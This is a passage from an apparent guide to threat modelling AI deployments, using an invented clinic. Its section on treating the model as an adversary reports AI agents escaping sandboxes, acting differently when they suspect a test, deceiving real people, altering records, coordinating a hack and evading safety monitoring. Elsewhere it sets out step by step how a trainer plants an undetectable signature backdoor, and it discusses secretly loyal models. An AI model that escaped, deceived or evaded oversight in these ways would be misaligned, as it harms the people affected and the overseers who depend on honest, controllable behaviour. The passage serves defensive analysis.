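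Some of these people don't know about the connection either. A hospital clerk who updates a letter template has no reason to think a clinic's AI assistant will read the letters, so the clerk won't ask the clinic about it. A team can still overlook a supplier with a contract if everyone considers it the purchasing department's responsibility, which could easily happen with sales software.

Tracing the material avoids these problems because the engineers can list it without knowing who is behind it. At the clinic, the IT contractor can look up which inboxes and records the assistant reads, which tools it can call and which packages are on the server. The team can then ask who could have changed each item.

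### How far back to trace

A trace could continue almost indefinitely, because the booking tool contains other people's libraries, those libraries depend on more libraries, and somebody wrote the compiler that built them all. A small clinic can't investigate everyone who wrote this code, and a list of 400 names wouldn't help it choose a defence.

The team can reasonably stop adding entries when the next party back in the supply chain could do only what a listed party already can, and the team would defend against both in the same way. It then widens the existing entry instead. For example, a programmer whose library is inside the booking tool could make the tool send false replies to the assistant, but so could the toolmaker. In both cases the clinic would restrict what the tool can see and what the assistant may do with its replies. The clinic can therefore cover both with the entry "the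 booking-tool maker, or anyone who can change its product".

The free libraries on the clinic's own server work in the same way. A library that another library depends on usually runs with the same permissions, and the contractor can control both by approving updates before installing them. The maintainers of both can go in one row, along with the site that distributes the libraries.

A trace can also end early at a person who filters the material. If a receptionist reads a hospital letter and types only the appointment date into the booking form, the trace ends there, because any hidden text in the letter doesn't reach the system. The hospital's letter writers stay on the list if the receptionist uploads the whole letter.

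This rule produces different lists for different organisations. Anthropic has to list the makers of its business software, because they can expose its internal messages and Anthropic can limit what their products connect to. A clinic that rents a model from Anthropic can list Anthropic and leave out those software makers, because it can't control what their products connect to. The clinic's own defence is to give Anthropic as little information about patients and staff as possible.

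One good reason to look further back is that several suppliers may depend on the same party, such as a cloud host or the maintainers of a popular library. A team that traces each supplier separately could miss this if it stops too soon. If the clinic has a second booking tool as a backup, it should ask both makers what they rely on, because a problem in a shared library could disable both tools on the same day.

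The team should also write down where it stopped. Batzolis and colleagues point out that an organisation that skips a stage of the lifecycle still carries that stage's risk. The clinic's note could be as short as this: "We stopped at the booking-tool maker. We don't know who supplies its software, and we will ask again when the contract is up for renewal."

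## Developers, platforms and the model itself as possible adversaries

A team that traces everything its system reads, learns from and runs will eventually reach its own employer. The team may be tempted to leave it off the list of possible adversaries, because people who write threat models mostly work for the developer or the deployer and think of that organisation as the one under attack.

The word "we" in Shostack's four questions puts the people writing the threat model, and their organisation, among the defenders. Managers also read the threat model, and few employees want to hand them a page on how managers might abuse the system. Security engineers have a more technical reason to leave out their own leaders. Many of their defences are access rules and logs that the organisation runs itself, so the people at the top can switch them off, and an entry on the chief executive would have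 few defences to list.

As a result, safeguards can end up covering only outside users. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on those contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and the cause may have been mundane, but a contractor can ask for something dangerous as easily as a customer can.

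Outside reviewers help, within limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of that report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only what the company wrote will find weak arguments more easily than they will notice people missing from the threat model. An outsider who writes the entries, like the clinic's patient representative, should do so before seeing the rest of the list.

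### Individual staff

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential designs for the supercomputers that train its AI models. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year copying files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Prosecutors said at trial that he copied more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while a 2025 indictment cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* alleged more than 1,000. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting his start-up, an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

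A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

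Google could hardly have predicted the copying when it hired Ding. Prosecutors said a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post several months after the copying began. A threat-model entry based on motive might therefore have been added too late, whereas one for "any engineer who can read the supercomputer designs" would have covered him from the day he got access.

The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI concerns meeting-room conversations, an asset that few diagrams of an AI system would show. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the criminal complaint accuses an engineer of hiding a recorder behind the television in a room he had no authority to enter. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, reported it to the FBI and fired him. The company has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

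A judge ordered the engineer held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had argued against his release by pointing to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In early November he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He was still in custody then, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) gives 17 November as the date of his next hearing. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted the recordings for, and the accusation has not been proved in court.

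If the accusation is true, being in the building mattered more than having a login. An access table should therefore cover places as well as files. At the clinic, it would include the cleaners, who have no account but may be alone with an unlocked screen. The table doesn't have to identify who might be backing an insider, although a state's backing would change how much skill and money to assume. The research organisation RAND ranks these resources in tiers.

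Employees who are about to leave need attention too. Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. Courthouse News reports that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued OpenAI after eight engineers and executives left in quick succession in 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. One had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. The judge found the claims against OpenAI insufficient because xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the thefts or that the former employees used stolen secrets there. A departing employee and the competitor that hires them need separate entries because one may be guilty without the other.

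All these people allegedly harmed their employer by taking information. An employee who can change a model's data, weights or instructions can harm its users instead, and the employer may have less reason to look for that.

### The developer and its leaders

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions that Grok receives on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said publicly that the change was unauthorised, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

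Outsiders couldn't check that account or tell whether an employee had acted alone or followed orders. The two cases need different defences. Requiring a second reviewer can stop an employee acting alone, but it does little against a leader who can give orders to both the employee and the reviewer. Publishing the model's instructions helps in either case, as long as the published text is what the model receives.

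A developer can also hide something in the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Suppose a bank pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company could proceed like this:

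1. It creates a pair of keys for digital signatures. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them.
2. It trains an honest model and adds a check that uses the public key. The check looks at unimportant details of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, and tests whether they form a valid signature.
3. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it gives the honest answer.

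Anyone without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a realistic amount of time, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption. The bank's testers could therefore send millions of applications without finding one for which the altered and original models give different outputs.

This construction works for any classifier, but it assumes that testers can only send queries. Somebody who could inspect the model's parameters might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that stays undetectable under full inspection of the parameters and training data, though only for much simpler models. In these models, one layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The malicious trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern,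 and distinguishing that distribution from an honest one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This second proof doesn't apply to modern language models, because training adjusts parameters throughout the model.

The result means that a deployer can't rely on testing to show that a developer hasn't planted a backdoor, though it isn't evidence that any company has planted one. The clinic can only query its rented model, and the signature trick doesn't depend on what the model is for, so in principle it should work for a chat assistant too. The clinic's best protection is to limit what the assistant can do. It might also break a trigger by altering the input slightly before it reaches the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise for that purpose.

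*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a political motive for a developer to build hidden behaviour into a model. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did enough of the work, the leader would no longer need these people. The researchers worry particularly about secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. A company's head could have such a loyalty trained into one generation of models. Those models might then help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until governments and armed forces were using models that had it.

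The argument depends on governments giving AI systems that much power, on a small group being able to plant the loyalty without colleagues noticing, and on auditors failing to find it. The cryptographic result only partly supports the last assumption. A signature backdoor activates only on an exact trigger that its owner supplies. A secretly loyal model would give auditors more to find, because it would have to recognise for itself when to act in many different situations.

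Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates as low the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, a form of sabotage in which somebody intentionally gives a model goals its developer or deployer didn't want. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, summarises the report's two reasons. Hiding a capable backdoor from Anthropic's monitoring would be difficult, and few people would have a motive, because people act in their own interest. The argument takes up about a page of the 186-page report, and the post calls it unsatisfying. The first reason is fair for an ordinary engineer but weaker for leaders, who have authority over the monitoring. The second is also weaker for leaders, because their self-interest is what Davidson and colleagues are worried about.

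An army or a ministry should probably include secret loyalties in its threat model. That would be out of proportion for a clinic, where the AI company is more likely to keep chats for longer than it promised or train on more of them than the clinic agreed to.

### Hosts and relays

A request to a rented model may pass through several companies. Encryption protects the text while it travels between them, but a company normally decrypts the text before processing it.

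| Party | What it can see | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Who connects, when, and how much data they exchange | Whether the connection works |
| Relay that passes requests to other companies' models | Every request and answer | The request, the answer and the choice of model |
| Developer that serves its own model | Every request and answer, and patterns across an account | The model version, its safeguards and any hidden instructions |
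| Cloud host that runs the model | Potentially everything in the computer's memory, including the weights | Potentially the weights and the answers; whether the service runs |

A model hub isn't in the table because it distributes files and never sees the conversations.

A provider can switch models without hostile intent. When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers the customer instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic discloses this, but it accuses Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. In either case, a deployer that tested one model may be getting answers from another. The deployer should list every party that could switch models and ask each whether it does.

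The developer's row should stay in the table even if the developer promises not to store customers' data. Help Net Security reports that some of Anthropic's business customers can have zero data retention, while Anthropic keeps others' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Zero retention limits what a thief or a curious employee could read later, but the company's computers still handle the text in readable form while processing it.

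Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, the service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Its threat model includes Apple's own administrators. Apple's published description of the design has five main parts:

- The iPhone encrypts each request for particular servers whose software it has checked. Apple's other machines, which pass the request along, can't read it.
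- The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Administrators have no remote login or debugging tool that would let them read requests, even during an outage.
- A relay run by another company hides the iPhone's internet address. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls one server to steer a chosen person's requests to it.
- Apple publishes the software for these servers in a public log that it can't quietly rewrite. The iPhone refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log.

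The last part lets outside researchers check what Apple would otherwise only be promising. Users still have to trust Apple for some things, because it makes the server chips and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. The design also protects only the privacy of requests. Apple still chooses the model, which could give wrong or slanted answers even if nobody reads the requests.

The clinic can't build anything like this because it doesn't control the servers or the patients' phones. But it can ask the AI company which of the cloud host's employees could read the clinic's traffic, and whether hardware or only company policy stops them.

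### The model: tool, component or adversary

The companies in that table are clearly parties, but security teams may disagree about whether the model is one too. They can treat it in at least three ways.

| The model as | What the team assumes | What the entry names | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that others steer | Harm comes from whoever controls the instructions | The e-mail sender, user or developer behind the instruction | Limits who can instruct the model and what it may do for them |
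| A faulty component | The model fails at a rate that tests can estimate | The task and the kind of failure | Tests, checks the output and plans for failures |
| An adversary | The model may pursue a goal nobody gave it and adapt when blocked | The model, with its access and abilities | Gives it as little access as possible and is wary of good test results |

Most of the entries for the clinic so far treat the assistant as a tool, as in David C's advice to imagine the attacker holding the model's tools, or as a component, as in tests of its medical advice.

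Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show why somebody might list the model itself as a possible adversary. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

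A team that treats the model as a component would see this as a failure rate that has fallen by more than 90%. It isn't the rate for everyday work, though, because few everyday tasks require breaking out. A team that treats the model as a possible adversary would also worry that it may behave better when it recognises a test. Text generated by Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than text from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

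In a separate set of tests, reviewers scored whether the model internally represented the situation as a test and whether this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met that standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The sandbox figure could therefore be about right or too low, so a deployer shouldn't copy it into a threat model as the chance of something going wrong.

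Real incidents don't all fit the same view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its operational security and two faults in the models. They may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. It seems reasonable to describe the models in these cases as faulty components.

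It fits less well with what the UK AI Security Institute saw in its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Gökmen (2026), in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*, reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 tests, mostly with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities, tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, and altered earlier records when somebody challenged it. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that the institute was testing the agents on offensive hacking, so in one sense they were doing what the testers had asked. But the testers hadn't asked them to deceive strangers.

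Hugging Face's investigators could classify their attackers more easily in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the company over several days, using an unauthorised message board. To the victim, another company's agents are outside attackers, whatever the reason for their behaviour. Any organisation with systems on the internet can list them that way without having an opinion on models' goals.

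A fault can also produce a model that defenders have to treat as an adversary. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In later simulations, although nobody had given it a hostile goal, the model was willing to attack other computer systems and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's released models didn't go as far in the same cybersecurity simulations.

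The three views can coexist as separate entries, just as one shopper can be a customer, an attacker and a victim. Which entries a system needs depends mostly on what the model can do. If the furniture shop's assistant only answered questions, the shop could list it as a tool and a component. An agent that runs code for hours with access to passwords should also have an entry as a possible adversary.

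### Whether an actor needs intent

A threat actor is a party that could deliberately cause harm. The usual objection to including the model itself is that an adversary has to want something, and a model doesn't want anything.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo about government agencies and their contractors, argues that an AI model can be an insider threat. The US government's definition covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes carelessness and honest mistakes. By that standard, an insider needs only authorised access and the ability to do damage with it, and a model on a classified network has both. However, most of the official definitions refer to "a person", so programmes that watch for insider risk may not cover models.

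This answer is useful but too broad. A backup program with a bug also has authorised access and can do damage unwittingly, but nobody would call it an adversary. Some models differ from it in how they respond to an obstacle. If an engineer blocks the backup program, it stops or fails in the same way again, whereas these models try another route. A defender has to plan for that whether or not the model has anything that deserves to be called "intent".

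A threat model only has to decide where to put defences, so it doesn't need the proof of intent that courts require to punish someone. Ding's espionage convictions were overturned for lack of proof about what he knew, but Google had lost the same files either way.

In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. Fear of prison may deter an employee but not a model. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake in many workplaces at once, which employees rarely do. Pistillo and colleagues themselves concede that bad behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to normal use.

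A better reason to hesitate is accountability, because an entry that blames the model can make it easy to forget who gave it access or skipped the tests. Writing a person's name beside each such entry fixes this. At the clinic, the assistant should get its own row in the access table, because its account can open every patient's record and no patient or receptionist has that much access. The entry might read: "The assistant, using an account that opens every record, sends one patient's notes to another while trying to finish a task. This harms the patient whose notes were sent. The practice manager decides what the account can open."

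## People who can be harmed without using the system

A list of attackers leaves out people who can't do anything to the system but can still be harmed by it, such as the patients who never use the clinic's assistant. The clinic found those patients by asking whose records the assistant can open. That question covers only one asset, so the team needs to search separately for other people who could be harmed.

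In this pass, the team goes through each asset and each kind of output and asks who would be harmed if it failed or somebody abused it. The team then asks whether each person could see the problem, refuse to be involved, and report it. Here is a start for the clinic.

| Asset or output | Who may pay | Can they see it? | Can they refuse? | Can they report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | A patient who always telephones | Only if the clinic tells them | Only if the clinic offers a way | Yes, once they know |
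| Family history in a record | The patient's sister, who uses another clinic | No | No | Yes, but she has no reason to contact this clinic |
| Medical advice in the chat | A baby whose parent follows it | No | No | Only through the parent |
| Replies to e-mails | The person who receives a wrong answer | They see the answer, but may not spot the mistake | They can telephone instead | Yes |

The more often the answer is no, the less the clinic can rely on complaints to learn of problems. Nobody will call the clinic on the sister's behalf, so the clinic has to look for leaks about her itself.

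*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts 499 incidents from two public databases by who was harmed and why. Most harmed people or organisations that hadn't interacted with the system. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, more than any other cause. When the victims were the system's users or makers, the most frequent cause was a false statement from the model, so testing a model's accuracy mostly protects the people who use it.

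An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found instead that most victims had been using the system. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes harm differently, and a separate study of speech generators supports this. Some of the gap may come from method, since the earlier researchers used language models to sort the incidents. Public databases also favour sensational cases such as deepfakes, so the exact proportions aren't reliable.

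### Tools for finding them

Value sensitive design, a method for considering human values while designing technology, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without interacting with either. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods, the first of which is this stakeholder analysis.

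*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) considers a case similar to the one in the table, a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. It names patients, families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators as indirect stakeholders. The category "families" would lead the clinic's team to the sister, who is not on any list of logins. A narrower definition from business research, quoted in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), would leave her out because it counts only people whose support an organisation needs in order to exist.

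Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) note in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that the broad definition of a stakeholder could in theory include every human on the planet, which is why later work limits the key stakeholders to people the technology "significantly" affects and leaves researchers to judge who they are. They also imagine a court tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the tool overestimates the risk, so the definition makes him a stakeholder whose views the designers should value. This is a serious problem for a design method but a smaller one for a threat model, because the people writing a threat model can include him without valuing his views. He belongs with the possible attackers because he gains from the tool's errors.

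Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* asks about customers and "non-customer stakeholders" separately, then offers four sentence patterns for describing harm. Filled in for the sister, they might read:

- Intended use: if the assistant summarises the patient's record for a referral, staff at the sister's own workplace could learn about her illness.
- Unintended use: if the patient asks the assistant to describe his family's health to an insurer, the insurer could learn about it.
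- System error: if the assistant confuses two records, her illness could appear in a stranger's chat.
- Misuse: someone who e-mails hidden instructions could obtain the notes and use them to blackmail her.

Only the last one has an attacker. Applying the patterns to one name on a list therefore identifies several different problems, three of which a search for attackers would miss. A companion page, Microsoft's *Types of harm*, lists categories to try in the patterns, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and rates each harm by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

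Regulation adds further categories of victim. Standards mostly use broad terms such as NIST's "affected individuals", but the list of banned practices in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II* is more specific. It covers people a system manipulates, "another person" who suffers as a result, people a system scores on their social behaviour, and identifiable people in sexual images. None of these bans is aimed at anything the clinic does, but the clinic can still use the word "identifiable". Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* explains that under EU data protection law, a person can be identifiable through a face, name, location, online identifier or other distinguishing feature. If a chat mentions that the patient's sister is head teacher of the village school, she is still identifiable after her name is removed.

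### People in sexual images

In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features. Users of X then created and shared large numbers of sexual images of women and girls without their consent (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). One of the women was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

A threat model based on the company's own assets could easily have missed these victims, because nobody stole anything from the company and the system did what its users asked. A user needs only a photograph of someone to make an image of her, so she can be harmed without having an account. She can't see the image being made or refuse to be in it, and may find out only when somebody shows it to her.

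Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The provisional deal in May applied the ban to systems made to generate such material, systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and deployers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

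Victims may struggle to use these rights at first. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed their regulators. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted by Tech Policy Press, objects that requiring victims to be identifiable sets a much higher threshold for protection. A picture that doesn't show a face might not be covered unless something else in it identifies the person.

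The developer of an image tool could write this entry: "A user could harm a classmate by using the tool to edit her photograph into a sexual image." The tool should refuse the request, and the developer should provide a reporting form that people can use without an account. Developers of downloadable models need the entry too. Every undressing tool whose model Li and colleagues could identify used an openly available one, such as Stable Diffusion. The developer of a downloadable model can't close a user's account, so it has to add any protection before release.

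### People in the data

Problems with how developers collected or used data contributed to 86 of the 499 incidents. The privacy cases were mostly about developers copying material from the internet. People usually can't tell that a developer has copied their words or pictures, and suing is a slow way to object. Some website owners who plant instructions for AI bots are trying to refuse in advance. The true number of cases is probably higher, since companies have little reason to report problems they find in their own data.

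Training data and retrieved records need separate entries because a different organisation can fix each one. If the assistant reveals the sister's illness from a record, the clinic can block access to that part of the record the same day. If a chat about her has gone into a training set, only the AI company can remove it, and a model already trained on it may retain some of the information.

When the clinic agreed to share chats for training, it also made a decision for people who were mentioned in them but had never used the system. A patient who agrees to share his chats can't consent for the sister he mentions. The clinic could leave out chats that mention another person's health, but it would need a reliable way to find them.

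### People whom a system judges

Evidence about people judged by a system they never see is harder to find, partly because people can't report a system they don't know about. Microsoft's examples, such as a hiring tool that recommends fewer candidates with female-sounding names, are hypothetical. But Li and colleagues found a group of incidents in which somebody presented false AI-generated information to a court. The opposing party in such a case could lose because of text they didn't know a model had written. The researchers also suspect that people hide much of their unapproved use of AI at work, which would keep other cases out of the databases.

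Even a careful threat model can misclassify these people as users. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes an eye clinic where a model examines scans and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and it counts both patients and doctors as "users". But the patient is only scanned, while the doctor receives the model's suggestions. Warnings on the doctor's screen and limits on the doctor's login don't tell the patient that a model was involved.

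Disclosure rules can miss such people as well. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But if a manager pastes a job application into a chatbot, the manager is the user, so the notice may not reach the applicant. The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems in employment, education and justice won't apply until 2 December 2027, under amendments described in the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

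Suppose the clinic lets its assistant sort e-mails by urgency. A patient who describes a worrying symptom in mild words might wait a week for a reply and assume the clinic is busy, not knowing that the assistant marked her message as routine. The clinic should tell people who e-mail that software sorts their messages, and have a receptionist look through the routine ones.

### People who supervise the system

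An overseer is a person who watches an AI system for errors and can correct or stop it, so attackers may target overseers. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, made a threat model of oversight itself.

Their data flow diagram connects the overseers to five other parts: the users, the AI system, the software that helps the overseers do their work, their superiors, and an outside advisory board. The overseers receive reports from users, operating data from the AI system, instructions from superiors and guidelines from the board, and they can intervene in the AI system. The diagram has five privilege boundaries (another name for trust boundaries), which here also mark where one party has the right to intervene in another's work.

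The researchers then apply STRIDE, drawing the overseers as a process instead of an external entity, so a team has to consider all six kinds of threat to the overseers, not just two. The assets include four conditions that overseers need to do their job: understanding the system, being able to intervene, controlling their own actions, and having the right intentions.

| What an attacker might do | What the overseer may lose |
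|---|---|
| Trick the overseer into revealing a login, then act in their name | Control of their own actions |
| Threaten the overseer | Control of their own actions |
| Bribe the overseer | The right intentions |
| Secretly change how the model behaves | Understanding of the system |
| Overload the overseer's network | The ability to intervene |

An AI agent could also take an overseer's login and bypass supervision. Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise manipulation and giving them a secure way to report threats and bribes. They identified these threats by reasoning about a general design, so their analysis doesn't show how often any of them occurs.

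The analysis also covers the overseer mainly as a way into the system. It lists the overseer's login as an asset, but not their safety. An overseer who receives threats at home is harmed even if they never give in, so a team should add an entry for harm to the overseer.

At the invented clinic, the receptionist who approves the assistant's draft replies is an overseer, whatever her job title. Someone who wants the clinic to send a false message might find it easier to pressure her than to fool the model. If unusual messages need approval from a second person, threatening one receptionist is no longer enough. At the eye clinic, the doctors both use the model and supervise it. A doctor who reports the model's mistake may have to admit relying on it, so somebody else should review a sample of the cases.

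### Where the threat model should stop

Security teams can reasonably object that including everybody who might suffer turns their work into a general impact assessment. Microsoft counts past and future generations and historic buildings as stakeholders, and electronic waste as a harm. Its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* also asks about benefits and whether the system suits its purpose. Security engineers have no special skill in answering such questions, and a list that tries to answer them all may make attackers such as fraudsters easy to overlook. But a team that considered harm only to users would miss most of the victims in Li and colleagues' incidents.

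One solution is to do harms modelling and threat modelling as separate exercises. *Harms Modelling*, from C2PA, which sets a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from, describes a taskforce that adapted Microsoft's list of harms while collaborating with colleagues who worked on threat modelling. A small clinic probably can't run two projects, so it needs a rule for sorting the entries.

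A workable rule is to include a person if the team can describe how a particular action, output or leak would hurt them, and could prevent, detect or limit that harm by changing the system, people's access to it, or how the team handles reports. The team refers other harms to whoever decides whether the clinic should have the assistant at all.

| Possible harm | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
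| The assistant reveals the sister's illness | Threat model | The clinic can restrict the record |
| Somebody threatens the receptionist to get a message approved | Threat model | The clinic can require a second approval |
| The receptionist loses her job because the assistant does it | Impact assessment | No security measure would help |
| Mining for computer parts pollutes a river | Impact assessment | The clinic can't trace the harm to anything its assistant does |
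| The assistant gives worse advice in some dialects | Both | The clinic can test the advice, but must also decide whether unequal service is acceptable |

This rule doesn't settle who is legally responsible. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their systems to make sexual deepfakes. Even if that is right, the developer of an image tool has to list the people in the pictures, because it can't choose appropriate safeguards without thinking about them.

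Not every victim needs a separate entry. The patient's sister, his former wife and his emergency contact would all be harmed by the same leak and protected by the same restriction on his record, so the clinic can list them together as "people named in somebody else's record".

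## Checking the list with security frameworks adapted to AI

So far the clinic's team has listed people by their access, by what they supply and by how the assistant could hurt them. The team can check this list against published security frameworks, which include problems a small team may never have seen. For each item in a framework, the team asks who could cause that problem at the clinic and who would suffer from it, then adds anyone missing from the list.

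Most frameworks list threats or techniques rather than people, so the team has to ask which people each entry involves. The check works better on a finished draft, because a team that began with a framework would probably stop at the people that framework brought to mind.

### STRIDE after AI

Microsoft adapted its security reviews to machine learning in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which matches each attack on a model to a parallel in ordinary security. For example, an attacker who alters an input until a classifier gives the answer they want has achieved a form of elevation of privilege, because they now control the model. Reconstructing private training data counts as information disclosure.

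Marshall and colleagues made a larger change to trust boundaries by telling teams to assume that attackers have compromised the training data and the organisation that supplies it. Their review questions include who can contribute to the training data and which partners can build their own service on top of the model. Their examples include people whom the original STRIDE procedure never requires a team to name: a malicious company that trains models for others, a customer who uploads poisoned data, trolls, and a partner who turns a face recognition service into a deepfake tool. The guidance is now mainly of historical interest because it predates chat assistants and the agents built on them.

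Two later versions of STRIDE change the procedure itself. STRIDE-AI, which Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani introduced in 2021, starts from machine-learning assets such as training data and models. The team works out how each asset could fail and matches each failure to a STRIDE category. ASTRIDE, from December 2025, adds a seventh category to the original six for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The new category describes a kind of attack, so a team using ASTRIDE still has to work out who might carry it out.

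### One check in full: a store of retrieved documents

Suppose the clinic plans to let its assistant search a store of patient leaflets, staff policies, hospital letters and incoming emails. Software splits each document into passages and indexes them. When somebody asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and gives them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

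In the original STRIDE table, only three of the six categories apply to a data store. But this store comes with processes that add and fetch documents, so the team needs all six.

If the clinic had instead started from a list of known attackers (data thieves, professional fraudsters, online trolls and foreign intelligence services), it would have missed the people in the last column below.

| Category | Question about the store | Somebody the list would miss |
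|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Who could make a document seem to come from someone else? | A patient who sends in a forged hospital letter to get stronger painkillers |
| Tampering | Who could add or change a passage without permission? | A receptionist who edits the cancellation policy to spare a friend the fee |
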